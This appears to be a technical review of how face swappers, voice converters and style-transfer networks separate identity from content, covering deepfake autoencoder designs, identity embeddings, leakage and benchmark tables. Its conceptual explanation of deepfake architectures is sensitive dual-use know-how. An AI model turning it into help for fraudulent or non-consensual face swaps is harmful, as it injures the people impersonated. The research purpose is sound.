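# Separating Identity from Content in Neural Networks: Evidence from Face Swapping, Style Transfer and Voice Conversion

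## What separating identity from content means

Face swapping, style transfer and voice conversion change one aspect of an image or a recording and keep the rest. A face swapper gives the person in a photograph or video another person's face while keeping the pose, expression and lighting. A voice converter turns a recording of one speaker into the same words in another speaker's voice. A style-transfer system renders a photograph in the style of a chosen painting. Neural networks now do all three well, and film studios and fraudsters use them.

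The techniques also matter to people with no interest in swapping faces. To give Ben's face Anna's smile, a network has to take the face from one picture and the smile from another, and a good result suggests that the two are separate somewhere inside the network. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls face swapping a testbed for studying how generative models separate identity from other attributes. Whether the face and the smile really are separate depends a good deal on what "separate" means. Researchers use the word, or more often "disentangled", for at least four properties, and a network can have one without the others.

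### Codes, probes and the common set-up

An encoder E is a network that turns an input x, such as a photograph, into a list or grid of numbers z = E(x), called the input's latent representation, or code. A decoder D turns a code back into an image or a sound. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the decoder's output matches the encoder's input. Training adjusts E and D to minimize the average of ‖x − D(E(x))‖, the distance between the original and the copy, over the training data. Nothing in this formula separates a face's identity from its expression, so if the code does separate them, the cause must be the architecture, the data or chance.

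A common way to find out whether a code contains a factor, such as a person's age, is to train a linear probe on it. Without changing the encoder, the experimenter collects the codes of many inputs for which the factor is already known and fits a formula b + λ·z, which multiplies each number in the code z by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. If the formula also predicts the factor correctly for inputs not used in the fitting, the factor can be read from the code with a weighted sum. *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space* (Luevano, Korshunov and Marcel, 2025) does essentially this with StyleGAN2, a generator that makes photorealistic faces from codes of 512 numbers. It fits a linear regression that predicts people's ages from the codes of their photographs. The weights λ also form a vector that points in the direction in which predicted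 age rises fastest, and the paper adds multiples of this vector to a face's code to make the face look older. However, reading a factor and changing it are different operations, and a probe that predicts a factor accurately doesn't guarantee that moving a code along its weights will change that factor in the output.

A face-swapping system takes two inputs, a picture to alter (x) and a picture of the new face (y). *Learning Disentangled Representation for One-Shot Progressive Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents FaceSwapper, which has one encoder for identity, another for attributes such as pose, expression and lighting, and a decoder that combines the two codes. The swapped image is D(E_attr(x), E_id(y)). Many other systems use some version of this design. They lack correct answers to train on because, as *DirectSwap* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) points out, real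 footage cannot show two different people performing exactly the same motion in the same scene. Many developers therefore use self-reconstruction, in which the model gets both codes from pictures of the same person and has to rebuild one of the pictures. A model trained this way combines codes from two different people only when someone uses it after training.

Papers use inconsistent names for the two inputs. In the face-swapping survey by Li and colleagues, the "source" supplies the face and the "target" supplies the pose and expression. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025) reverses these terms, as is normal for voice conversion, so the source speaker supplies the words and the target speaker supplies the voice. *MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026) deals with faces, but it calls the person whose face should appear the "target" and the other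 picture the "driving image". From here on, "content input" means the image or recording whose expression, scene or words the result should keep, and "identity input" means the one whose face, style or voice should appear in the result.

### Who decides what counts as identity

The task determines what counts as identity and what counts as content. Nothing in a photograph marks the eyes as identity and the smile as content. According to Li and colleagues, an early face swapper by Korshunova and colleagues treated identity as the "style" and facial movement as the "content". Li and colleagues designed their own FaceSwapper the same way. By contrast, when someone repaints a portrait in the manner of Van Gogh, the sitter's identity is part of the content, and only the brushwork should change.

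Gabbay and Hoshen (2019), in *Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement*, used one method to separate identity from content in several ways, with the labels determining the split each time. They call the identity side the "class". In photographs of celebrities, the class was the person and the content was the expression. In a set of posed expressions, the class was the expression and the content was everything else, including who the person was. In photographs of toys, the camera's elevation was part of the class in one experiment and part of the content in another.

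Researchers disagree about where identity ends and content begins, even for faces and voices. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Head Swapping in Real-World Scenarios*, tabulate what each input supplies in face swapping and in head swapping, a related task that replaces the whole head. In their table, face shape and hairstyle come from the content input in face swapping and from the identity input in head swapping. Cheng and colleagues also work on face swapping, but they count the jawline as identity. When the result follows the jawline of the content input, they score it as leakage, meaning information about one factor in a place that should be free of it. The same face swap can therefore be correct by Kang's table and fail Cheng's metric. Cheng and colleagues do treat hair as content, and they complain that the face-recognition networks used to score identity respond to hairstyle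 and hair colour anyway.

Age is also hard to classify as identity or content. Luevano and colleagues treat it as something that can change while the person stays the same. But when Wang and colleagues generate a new identity for their training videos, the prompt that specifies the identity includes an age group along with sex, build and hair. Even when the goal is to age a face without changing the person's identity, whether the result counts as the same person varies with the face-recognition system used. Luevano and colleagues therefore checked their results with two systems, and they criticise earlier work for relying on one.

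In speech, the unclear cases are accent and rhythm. Accent conversion aims to change only the accent while keeping the words and the speaker's other characteristics, so it treats accent as neither content nor identity. The separation is imperfect. In *Partial Accent-Control Editing in Frozen Speech Representations for Accent Conversion*, Qu, Panariello and colleagues (2026) report that their edits somewhat reduce similarity to the original speaker. For anyone trying to hide a speaker's identity, accent is clearly part of that identity. In *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation*, Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2026) found that the accent cues some anonymisation systems leave behind help an attacker re-identify the speaker. King observes that it is unclear what an ordinary voice converter should do when its two speakers have different accents, and the vast majority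 of published work ignores the issue.

The best measurement of how well supposed content can identify a person comes from rhythm. In *Rhythm Features for Speaker Identification*, Mehlman, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) replaced each recording with a string of letters, one for every 20 milliseconds, so that a drawn-out vowel became a run of repeated letters and the sound itself was removed. They trained a network to name the speaker from the string. On audiobook readings by 1,166 people, it reached 39% accuracy, averaged over speakers, where guessing would give 0.09%. On recordings of celebrities speaking in varied situations, accuracy was only about 3%, still well above chance. Mehlman and colleagues reduced the influence of word choice by limiting the network to a few neighbouring letters, but word choice may still account for some of this accuracy. Even so, rhythm evidently carries identity,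 at least when people read aloud. Typical voice converters copy rhythm from the content input. *Rhythm Modeling for Voice Conversion* (2023) treats this as a defect and introduces a converter that also imitates the new speaker's rhythm.

King concludes that only a specific use case can settle what a converter should keep, and adds that research papers rarely state one. Any claim about separation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what is being separated from what, and for which purpose. "The system leaks identity" may mean that the network is faulty, or that people disagree about whether the jawline is part of identity.

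### Four claims

Once the task determines what is content and what is identity, the claim that a system separates them could mean any of the following.

1. Convincing swap. Given the content code of one input and the identity code of another, the decoder produces an output that the chosen judges accept as having the content of the one and the identity of the other.
2. No leftover information. The content code holds no information about identity.
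3. Separate subspaces. A subspace is the set of all combinations of some given vectors. Every code is a sum m + u + v, in which m is constant, u depends on content alone and lies in one subspace, v depends on identity alone and lies in another, and these subspaces have only the zero vector in common.
4. One-vector edit. Adding one fixed vector to a code changes one factor in a chosen way and leaves the other alone, whatever the rest of the code contains.

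Whether a swap is convincing depends on its output, which must be judged on both identity and content. In a user study in *Face Time Traveller* (2026), an ageing method called HRFAE scored high on preserving identity mainly because it hardly aged the faces. A face swapper that returned its content input unchanged would do equally well on expression, but it would transfer no identity.

Gabbay and Hoshen adopt the condition of no leftover information. They require the mutual information between the content code and the class to be zero, so that someone who sees the code can guess the class no better than someone who does not, whatever method they use. One classifier that predicts the class from the code is enough to refute a claim that this condition holds, but a classifier that fails does not prove the claim, because another might succeed. The condition can also be impossible to meet, whatever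 the network. If the task counts rhythm as content, then a code that preserves rhythm faithfully must carry information about the speaker, because rhythm does. King notes that even a plain transcript contains traces of who was talking.

The 3D morphable model, a standard description of face geometry that Li and colleagues review, is a classic example of separate subspaces built in by hand. It represents the shape of a face as an average face plus B_id·α plus B_exp·β. The columns of B_id are directions in which faces differ from person to person, those of B_exp are directions in which expressions differ, and α and β set how far to move along each. As long as the two sets of directions do not overlap, changing the expression leaves the identity part untouched. Whether networks learn anything similar without having it designed in is an empirical question. The age edit by Luevano and colleagues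 is an attempt at a one-vector edit. The hope that such edits work widely in language models rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the family of claims that networks represent concepts as directions or subspaces.

### A good swap with the identity still inside

A small example shows how far apart these properties can be. Let e be an expression, say how wide the mouth is open, on a scale from 0.00 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. Let p be the person, 0 for Anna and 1 for Ben. The content encoder outputs the single number

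z = e + 0.001p.

Ben with his mouth at 0.37 gets the code 0.371, and Anna with the same expression gets 0.370. Suppose the decoder is smooth, meaning that a small change in the code makes a small change in the picture, and that it draws the mouth 40z pixels open and takes the rest of the face from the identity input. The leftover trace of Ben then opens the mouth by an extra 0.04 of a pixel. Nobody will see that, so the swap is convincing and the first claim holds. The second claim fails as badly as it can, because p can always be recovered exactly from the third decimal of the code.

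A linear probe would not detect this. On a single number, a linear classifier picks a cut-off and labels everything above it Ben and everything below it Anna, or the reverse. Anna's and Ben's codes alternate along the whole scale of 200 possible codes, so the best cut-off gets 101 of them right, or 50.5%. A researcher who ran only this probe would report that the content code contained almost no information about identity.

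This number is contrived, but it illustrates a real problem. Gabbay and Hoshen point out that a continuous variable can in principle store unlimited information, so shrinking a code does little to remove identity from it unless its values are also made less precise. They therefore add random noise of a fixed size to the content code during training. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would be enough to hide p, since even a reader who already knew e would guess p correctly only about 52% of the time. But the noise also obscures the content. Its standard deviation equals one step of the expression scale, so rounding the noisy code to the nearest step recovers the exact expression only about 38% of the time.

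### Which claims follow from which

A convincing swap does not imply that the code has linear structure. In any system that swaps well, we could scramble the code with a nonlinear but reversible function after the encoder and unscramble it just before the decoder, without changing any output. The scrambled code would hold the same information because the function is reversible, but subspaces and fixed edit vectors may not survive. The last two claims are entirely about how a network lays out its codes, which the first two don't depend on.

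The absence of leftover information does not guarantee a convincing swap either. An encoder that outputs the same number for every input leaks no identity, but it also preserves no content. A less extreme version of this problem occurs in practice. Liu and Thermos (2020), in *Measuring the Biases and Effectiveness of Content-Style Disentanglement*, removed or relaxed design constraints in three models and found a "sweet spot" beyond which forcing more separation can hurt performance.

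A more troubling reason applies even when the autoencoder rebuilds every picture perfectly. Suppose each picture shows Anna or Ben with their mouth open or shut, and all four combinations are equally common. Suppose also that the content code is 1 when Anna's mouth is open or Ben's is shut, and 0 otherwise. Either code is then equally likely to come from Anna or Ben, so the code contains no information about the person. A decoder that also receives the correct identity can still draw the mouth correctly. But a swap fails. Anna's open mouth gives a code of 1, and the decoder draws a shut mouth when it receives a 1 with Ben's identity. Self-reconstruction doesn't reveal this problem because it never pairs Anna's content code with Ben's identity.

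Separate subspaces are a stronger property. If v depends on identity alone, subtracting Anna's v from Ben's gives a single vector that, when added to any code of Anna's, produces the code of Ben with the same expression. Decoding the result gives a convincing swap if the decoder handles that combination of person and expression well. If content and identity are also statistically independent in the data, u alone holds no information about identity. However, separate subspaces do not guarantee that one vector works from every starting point. The step from Anna to Ben may be useless for changing Clara, and a single "ten years older" vector works only if equal steps in age are equal steps along one line.

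The implication does not run backwards. In the code z = e + 0.001p, adding 0.001 turns each of Anna's codes into Ben's and leaves the expression alone, so a one-vector edit exists. But the code is a single number, and a line has no room for two separate subspaces. (The decoder barely responds to the edit, either, so whether a change in the code shows in the picture is a further thing to check.)

Finally, if adding one vector to a code can change its identity, the code still contains leftover information about identity. Suppose adding the same nonzero vector to any of Anna's codes turns it into one of Ben's, and both people show the same range of expressions equally often. Their codes then form the same cloud of points in two different places, so a code's position gives some information about whose it is. Likewise, showing that a vector can change the speaker in a speech code also shows that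 the code contains information about the speaker.

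## One encoder and two decoders: where a face swapper keeps identity

The face swapper that gave deepfakes their name has one encoder and two decoders, one for each person in the swap. It has no identity encoder and no identity code. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020) traces it to a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who at the end of 2017 was posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, report that they made most of their 100,000 fake clips this way because most public deepfakes came from such programs. Researchers have since largely moved to other designs, but this one matters here because it can swap faces well even if the encoder's code contains no identity.

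### Training and swapping

Suppose someone has footage of Anna and wants Ben's face in it, with Anna's expressions. The program crops the faces out of many frames of each person and lines them up. It then trains the encoder E and the decoders D_A and D_B to minimize the sum of two reconstruction losses:

L_A = average of ‖x − D_A(E(w(x)))‖ over Anna's pictures x

L_B = average of ‖y − D_B(E(w(y)))‖ over Ben's pictures y

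Here w is a random warp, a slight distortion of the face that changes every time. The encoder gets the distorted picture, but the decoder has to produce the undistorted one. Anna's pictures adjust only E and D_A, and Ben's adjust only E and D_B. In FakeApp, an early program of this kind, a finished model is three files, which Zucconi's *A Practical Tutorial for FakeApp* lists as an encoder, a decoder A and a decoder B. To make the swap, the program runs a frame x of Anna through the encoder and then through Ben's decoder,

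swapped face = D_B(E(x)),

and pastes the result back into the frame.

The warp makes it harder for the decoder to copy, because the code comes from a face with the wrong proportions and Ben's decoder has to get Ben's proportions from its own weights. The documentation of the *training package* in Faceswap, an open-source program, also describes an option that warps each face towards a similar face of the other person, which should make Anna's and Ben's codes more alike. But the warp may not be essential, since StrangeAI's developers say they removed it from *faceswap pytorch*, another implementation, and still got a working swap.

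The way a program measures the distance ‖·‖ affects which content survives. DeepFaceLab, a popular program described by Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020) in *DeepFaceLab*, combines squared pixel error with a measure of structural difference. The eyes take up only about 5.6% of a face, so mistakes there add little to the total. Wilson, Shic and Jain (2023), in *Introducing Explicit Gaze Constraints to Face Swapping*, measured the direction of gaze in DeepFaceLab swaps of 12 pairs of faces and found it off by 6.0 degrees on average. Adding a loss term for gaze reduced the error to 4.7 degrees, although they measured this with the same gaze-estimation network they had used in training. DeepFaceLab's own option to give the eyes and mouth more weight, which does not involve that network, did almost as well.

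### Why the encoder is shared, and why that is not enough

Zucconi explains in *Understanding the Technology Behind DeepFakes* that two autoencoders trained separately would be incompatible because they would represent faces by different features. The loss does not fix what the numbers in a code mean, since a decoder can learn to undo any reversible scrambling of them. One training run could use the seventh number for how open the mouth is, and another for the angle of the head. A decoder from the second run might then turn Anna's open mouth into a tilt of Ben's head.

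With a shared encoder, any such scrambling changes both people's codes in the same way. But the losses don't force Anna's smile and Ben's smile to have similar codes. The swapped face D_B(E(x)) appears in neither loss. Ben's decoder trains only on codes of Ben's pictures, so its output for other codes is unconstrained. There is little reason to expect a good swap unless Anna's codes fall among Ben's.

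A small example makes this precise. Suppose the shared encoder outputs two numbers (e, p), where e is the expression and p is 0 for Anna and 1 for Ben. Ben's decoder starts by computing

h = a·e + k·p + b

and draws Ben's face from h. In training, p is always 1, so the loss depends only on the sum k + b. Training cannot distinguish k = 0 and b = 5 from k = 5 and b = 0. At the swap, Anna's code has p = 0, so h = a·e + b. With b = 5, the decoder gets exactly what it would get from Ben with the same expression, and the swap is perfect. With b = 0, h is too low by 5, and the output may not look like a face at all. The two networks have the same losses.

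For the same reason, a low loss does not mean that the swap works. Faceswap's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises users to judge the swap by the preview images instead.

In practice the codes often overlap well enough. In *High-Resolution Neural Face Swapping for Visual Effects*, Naruniec, Helminger and colleagues (2020) at Disney's research lab extended the design to one encoder and eight decoders. They state that they enforce no consistency on the swaps, but they still got photorealistic faces at 1024 × 1024 resolution. However, when they trained the network at full resolution from the start, instead of beginning with small, coarse images, it drew reasonable faces that often ignored the pose and expression of the content input.

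Results also depend on which people the network is trained on, and how many. Dolhansky and colleagues paired people of similar appearance because this tended to give better swaps. Zucconi used the method to turn apples into kiwis, but thinks it is unlikely to turn faces into fruit. Naruniec and colleagues found that training on more people helped. Their eight-decoder network could draw a person with closed eyes or a protruding tongue even when that person's own footage lacked the expression, and networks trained on only two people did worse. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, but their explanation is plausible: with more people, the encoder learns a richer representation of faces in general.

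DeepFaceLab also has an option called TrueFace, which makes Anna's and Ben's codes more alike during training. The option would be redundant if the reconstruction losses already did this. In tests by Petrov and colleagues on one version of the two-decoder design, TrueFace reduced the average error in head pose from 1.33 to 0.99 and left the identity score unchanged. But the pose errors varied so much between frames that the improvement is only suggestive.

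### The shared-latent-space assumption

Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017), in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*, state the missing condition as an explicit assumption. Their system, UNIT, translates images of one kind into another, such as sunny streets into rainy ones, without any matched pairs to learn from. They assume that there are encoders E₁ and E₂ and decoders G₁ and G₂ such that, for every pair of corresponding images (x₁, x₂),

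E₁(x₁) = E₂(x₂) = z, G₁(z) = x₁ and G₂(z) = x₂.

In face swapping, corresponding images would be pictures of Anna and Ben with the same expression, pose and lighting. The deepfake design uses a single encoder, so E₁ = E₂.

The assumption implies cycle consistency, which means that translating an image and then translating it back returns the original. Encoding x₁ gives z, decoding z with G₂ gives x₂, encoding x₂ gives z again, and decoding z with G₁ gives x₁. But a translation can be cycle-consistent without satisfying the assumption. In the earlier example, Anna's open mouth became Ben's shut one, and her shut mouth became his open one. Translating back returns the original picture, but corresponding pictures do not have the same code.

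The assumption says only that suitable networks exist, and training still has to find them. UNIT's two encoders share their last layers and its two decoders share their first ones, but Liu and colleagues stress that this alone does not guarantee equal codes for corresponding images. Even equal codes could mean different things in the two domains. They therefore add discriminators, networks that learn to tell real images from translated ones, and train the rest of the system to fool them. Unlike in the original deepfake design, the translated image now affects the loss. A discriminator would catch the example network with b = 0 if its output stopped looking like a face. It would not catch the exchange of open and shut mouths, because Ben with his mouth shut still looks like Ben. (MUNIT, a later system, assumes that images share only part of their code.)

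If the assumption holds exactly, and Anna and Ben appear with the same expressions, poses and lighting equally often, their codes have the same distribution. No classifier could then do better than chance at telling whose face a code came from. An ideal shared latent space therefore has no identity direction.

### Identity in the decoder's weights

A deepfake program changes the face by sending the same code E(x), unedited, to a different decoder, so whatever makes the output look like Ben and not Anna must come from the difference between D_B and D_A. *SimSwap* (2021), which introduced a later face swapper, argues that in the original design the new identity is in the decoder's weights, while the encoder's features still mix the old identity with the attributes.

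A successful swap is therefore not evidence that the code has an identity direction. In the example network with codes (e, p), k = 0 and b = 5, a linear probe can identify the person from the code without error, and adding (0, 1) to any of Anna's codes gives Ben's code for the same expression. If the encoder output only e, there would be no identity direction, but every swap would be the same. Even in the original network, the direction is useless for changing a face, because Ben's decoder ignores p and Anna's decoder was never trained to draw Ben.

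A decoder's weights can also contain more than what people usually mean by identity. Naruniec and colleagues trained two decoders for one volunteer, one on indoor footage and the other on outdoor footage in which the sun made him squint. Given the same input, the two decoders produced faces whose eyes were open to different degrees. Most people would call a squint an expression, but it was typical of the outdoor footage, so the decoder could learn it along with the shape of his nose. As in Gabbay and Hoshen's experiments, the way the developers grouped the pictures determined what counted as identity.

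### LIAE: one decoder and two intermediate networks

DeepFaceLab has two main structures, DF and LIAE. DF is essentially the original design with an extra shared network between the encoder and the two decoders. Petrov and colleagues found that DF's swaps kept too little of the content input, such as its lighting, and introduced LIAE to improve this. LIAE uses one encoder and one decoder for both people and puts the parts that differ by person between the encoder and the decoder.

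There are two intermediate networks. One processes both people's pictures, and the other processes only those of the person in the content footage, here Anna. DeepFaceLab calls them InterAB and InterB, but I_both and I_Anna are easier to follow. The decoder always receives two codes joined end to end:

| Step | First half | Second half | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on Ben | I_both(Ben) | I_both(Ben) | Ben |
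| Training on Anna | I_both(Anna) | I_Anna(Anna) | Anna |
| Swap | I_both(Anna) | I_both(Anna) | Ben's face with Anna's expression |

Wilson and colleagues suggest that the first half contains the attributes and the second half contains the identity. In their view, I_both never has to represent Anna's identity during training, so its output becomes "hardwired" to Ben's. This may describe how the decoder uses the two halves, but it can't be quite right about what they contain, because Ben's two halves are the same vector and so contain the same information. The losses also don't prevent I_both from passing on Anna's identity in the first half. If it does and the decoder uses that information, the swap will look partly like Anna.

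LIAE supports a stronger conclusion than DF. Given the same frame of Anna, the same decoder draws Anna or Ben depending on the second half of its input, so the difference between the two people passes through the network's activations. For a frame x, the change in that half is I_both(x) − I_Anna(x). If this difference were the same for every frame, it would be a fixed vector that turns Anna into Ben. A good swap doesn't require a fixed vector, because the difference could vary with Anna's expression and pose. Anyone with a trained model could check whether it varies by computing it for many frames.

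### Identity as a vector

Training a separate model for every pair of people quickly becomes impractical as the number of people grows. Dolhansky and colleagues had 857 people in their initial training set, or over 360,000 pairs. At about one day per pair on one graphics processor, training all the models would have taken roughly 1,000 processor-years. A swapper that works for anyone has to get the identity from a picture at the time of use, and most such systems use a face-recognition network to do this.

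ArcFace, which Deng, Guo and colleagues published in 2019, is the usual example. It turns a photograph into a vector, called an embedding, and two photographs of the same person should give vectors that point in nearly the same direction. During training, ArcFace also learns a reference vector for each person in the training set. A photograph's score for a person is proportional to cos θ, where θ is the angle between its embedding and that person's reference vector. For the correct person, training uses cos(θ + m) instead, with a fixed margin m. This lowers the correct score, so the network has to move the embedding closer to the correct reference vector. After training, the reference vectors are no longer needed, and the network can compare photographs of people who were not in the training set.

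Li, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *FaceShifter*, used a network of this kind, with its weights frozen, as the identity encoder. A second encoder, which they trained, represents the content input's attributes as grids of features at eight levels of detail. At each level, the generator normalizes its current activations to h̄ and computes two versions of them:

identity version: γ_id·h̄ + β_id

attribute version: γ_att·h̄ + β_att

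The scales γ_id and shifts β_id come from the identity embedding, and γ_att and β_att come from the attribute grid. The generator then mixes the two versions with a mask of values between 0 and 1, which it also computes from h̄. Li, Bao and colleagues displayed the masks and found that the identity version had the most influence at the coarser levels. At the middle levels, it mattered mainly around the eyes, the mouth and the outline of the face.

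FaceShifter is also trained on swaps. In 80% of its training examples, the two inputs are different pictures, so there is no correct output to compare with. Instead, training uses an identity loss, 1 − cos(v(output), v(identity input)), where v is the identity embedding, and an attribute loss, the squared distance between the attribute codes of the output and the content input. A discriminator also scores the output's realism. The pixel-by-pixel reconstruction loss applies only when the two inputs are the same picture.

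In a test on existing videos, a different face-recognition network matched 97.4% of FaceShifter's swaps to the right person, against 82.0% for the original deepfake method. FaceShifter also preserved expressions better. The comparison may overstate FaceShifter's advantage, since Petrov and colleagues complain that the deepfakes in that collection came from poorly trained, low-resolution models.

SimSwap stays closer to the old design, with an encoder and a single decoder. It inserts the identity embedding between them by rescaling and shifting the encoder's features. Those features mix identity with attributes, so SimSwap modifies all of them and relies on the training losses to determine what should change. *MobileFaceSwap* (2022) combines the two approaches by using an identity vector to predict or modulate the weights of a small swapping network, which then hold the identity. The network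 has about 0.4 million parameters.

These systems at least allow experiments on identity that the two-decoder design does not. For example, a researcher can average Anna's and Ben's embeddings and see whether the output looks like someone in between. But the fact that identity enters as a vector is a decision by the designers, not a discovery about how networks organize faces. And it does not make the swap a one-vector edit. In FaceShifter, replacing Anna's embedding with Ben's changes the identity version of the activations by

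(γ_Ben − γ_Anna)·h̄ + (β_Ben − β_Anna).

The first term depends on h̄, which varies with expression, pose and lighting, so the change is the same for every picture only if the two people have the same scales.

A good swap does not show that the attribute code is free of identity either. FaceShifter's attribute loss pushes the output to match the content input's attribute code, including any identity in it. *Reinforced Disentanglement for Face Swapping without Skip Connection* (2023) reports that the outline of the original face leaks into FaceShifter's results.

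### What newer swappers use

Face swappers still use identity embeddings, although the generators built around them have changed. *NullSwap* (2025) calls injecting these embeddings the popular approach for arbitrary faces, and *MotionSwap* (2025) still builds on SimSwap, adding attention layers to its generator. Other recent systems use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in steps. *Realistic and Efficient Face Swapping* (2024) trains one to fill in a missing face, guided by features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. This gave realistic pictures but transferred identity poorly, so the method adds an identity loss.

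*DreamID* (2025) also uses a diffusion model and an identity loss, but it changes the training data as well. It starts with two pictures of the same person, A₁ and A₂, and uses an existing face swapper to put someone else's face on A₂. The new model receives this fake as its content input and A₁ as its identity input, so the correct output is A₂. Because the correct output is known, training can penalize the exchange of open and shut mouths, which cycle consistency and a discriminator both miss. The weakness of this method is that the existing swapper may leave traces of the original face in the fake. The new model can then learn to rely on those traces, which will be absent when the content input is a real picture of someone else.

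## Identity leakage in face swapping

The traces of an old face that can mislead DreamID are an example of identity leakage, in which a swap keeps something of the person it should have replaced. Often it keeps the outline of the face, so Ben's eyes and mouth end up on Anna's jaw. This is a defect for a film studio, but it is also useful evidence about separation, because a swapper can't reproduce Anna's jaw unless some part of the system has information about it.

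### The self-reconstruction shortcut

Self-reconstruction encourages leakage because both inputs show the same person, so the network can copy the face from the content input and ignore the identity input.

A small calculation shows how strongly the loss favours this. Suppose the only thing that matters is the width of the jaw, and the network draws it as a weighted average of two readings:

drawn width = a·(reading from the content input) + (1 − a)·(reading from the identity input).

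During training, both inputs show the same person, and the content input shows the jaw exactly as it should appear in the output. The identity input is another photograph of that person, perhaps from another angle, so the jaw width estimated from it has a random error with variance σ². If the network draws a weighted average of the two widths, with weight a on the content input and 1 − a on the identity input, its average squared error is (1 − a)²σ². This error is smallest at a = 1, so the network with the lowest training error copies the jaw from the content input. If this network is later given Anna as the content input and Ben as the identity input, it draws Anna's jaw instead of Ben's.

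Training on actual swaps, as FaceShifter does for most of its examples, lets the identity loss penalize some of this leakage. However, that loss comes from a face-recognition network, and Cheng and colleagues note that such networks respond little to face shape. Developers also cannot withhold the content input, because it must supply the expression, pose and lighting.

### Skip connections and face-shaped masks

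An encoder usually shrinks a picture to a small code through coarser and coarser grids of features. A skip connection bypasses this code by copying one of the early, fine grids straight to the decoder. This helps the decoder reproduce hair and background, but the fine grids also contain the face being replaced. *Reinforced Disentanglement for Face Swapping without Skip Connection* tested the effect of this by removing the skip connections from FaceShifter. Identity retrieval improved by 8% relative to the original, while pose got 24% worse and expression 48% worse.

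The paper then repeats the comparison with its own system, WSC-swap. The test used 100 portraits, each serving as the identity input for swaps onto the other 99. Removing the skip connections raised the average similarity between a swap and its identity input from 0.571 to 0.726. Swaps of the same person onto different faces also became more alike, as expected if less of those faces gets through. But PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel measure of fidelity, fell from 28.7 to 24.7 decibels, and the errors in pose and expression rose slightly.

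The paper compares this trade-off to a seesaw, but its full system largely avoids it. WSC-swap has one encoder for pose and expression inside the face and another for everything outside it. An extra network is trained to predict the identity being replaced from the facial code, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. Identity similarity reached 0.743, the errors in pose and expression were lower than in the version with skip connections, and PSNR recovered to 28.3. Much of the earlier trade-off apparently came from making a single code represent both facial expression and background.

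WSC-swap's extra network directly addresses the second of the four claims, that the content code holds no information about identity. But the paper's scores all measure finished swaps, so they don't establish that the code itself is free of identity information.

Identity can also leak through masks. Many diffusion-based swappers blank out the face in the content input and have a generator fill the hole. This removes the pixels of Anna's face, but the hole keeps its shape. In self-reconstruction, filling the hole exactly to its edge is always correct, so the generator can learn to reproduce that shape.

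### MYSTIQUE

MYSTIQUE, which Cheng and colleagues at Netflix and two universities published in November 2026, tries to close all of these routes. Its generator is a large pretrained image model, which receives information through four streams. The identity stream reads up to 24 photographs of the new person, cropped to the face, ears and neck. The other three streams read the content input:

- The expression stream has a geometry branch, which outputs 128 points in 3D that follow the face, and a latent branch, which outputs a learned description of the expression.
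- The lighting stream turns the face into a 16 × 16 grid of features.
- The scene stream gets the picture with the face removed.

Cheng and colleagues train MYSTIQUE in three stages. First, they train the identity encoder to reconstruct people from other photographs of them, with no content input to copy from. Then they freeze the encoder and train the system to transfer identity. They add the lighting stream last. Because the later stages use self-reconstruction, the system could learn to copy from the content input, and MYSTIQUE uses three strategies to guard against this.

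A random block mask replaces the face-shaped hole. It hides 95% to 99% of the picture in square blocks, so its edges are unrelated to the edges of the face.

Self-augmentation distorts the picture that the expression stream reads. It moves the outline of the face by up to 12% and also changes the ratio of width to height, while the correct output remains the undistorted picture. In the jaw example, this adds a random error with variance τ² to the content reading. If the two errors are independent, the average squared error becomes a²τ² + (1 − a)²σ², which is smallest at

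a = σ²/(σ² + τ²).

When the two errors are equally large, the best a is 1/2 instead of 1. The best a reaches 0 only if the identity reading is perfect, so this kind of distortion should reduce leakage but not eliminate it.

Face randomization changes the person as well. For 30% of the examples in the second half of the identity-transfer stage, the expression stream receives a redrawn version of the content input, in which an image generator has replaced the person with someone of a different sex and age but the same expression. The correct output is still the original picture, so copying identity from the redrawn input increases the loss. DreamID's training data work in a similar way. MYSTIQUE's weak point is that the redrawn people still resemble the originals. A recognition network gave them an average similarity of 0.39 to the original photographs, compared with 0.73 for two photographs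 of the same person and 0.01 for strangers.

The lighting stream is trained on pictures in which an earlier face-swapping model, InSwapper, has replaced the face. One version of this stream also took in the ears and neck, which InSwapper doesn't change. When Cheng and colleagues used that version to put a younger person's face on an older person's picture, some of the older person's wrinkles appeared in the result. The unchanged ears and neck in the training pictures were a correct cue to the original person's identity, and the network had learned to use it.

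### How much of the jaw gets through

Swaps between real pictures have no correct result to compare them with, so Cheng and colleagues made 348 pairs from 29 computer-generated characters. For each pair, they rendered the correct result, which shows the new character with the camera, expression and lighting of the content input.

They then measured how far a swap's jawline moves when the content input's jawline moves. This slope, the leak, is 0 if the content jawline has no effect on the swap and 1 if the swap copies it, like the weight a in the example. They also measured the contour distance, the average gap between the swap's jawline and the correct one, in units of half the distance between the eyes. The last two columns of the table come from tests on real photographs.

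| System | Jawline leak | Contour distance | Recognition score | Trials in which raters found MYSTIQUE's result more like the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSwap | 0.95 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 97% |
| FaceDancer | 0.91 | 0.122 | 0.394 | 81% |
| GHOST | 0.90 | 0.132 | 0.548 | 99% |
| BlendFace | 0.86 | 0.119 | 0.487 | 92% |
| InSwapper | 0.81 | 0.116 | 0.715 | 98% |
| HifiFace | 0.78 | 0.138 | 0.528 | 100% |
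| Face-Adapter | 0.60 | 0.138 | 0.501 | 73% |
| DreamID-V | 0.52 | 0.149 | 0.550 | 79% |
| MYSTIQUE | 0.34 | 0.083 | 0.601 | – |
| Content input, unchanged | 1.00 | 0.128 | – | – |

The first six systems insert a face-recognition embedding and repaint the inner face, but mostly keep the original jaw. SimSwap leaks the most even though it has no skip connections, so removing them is not enough to prevent leakage.

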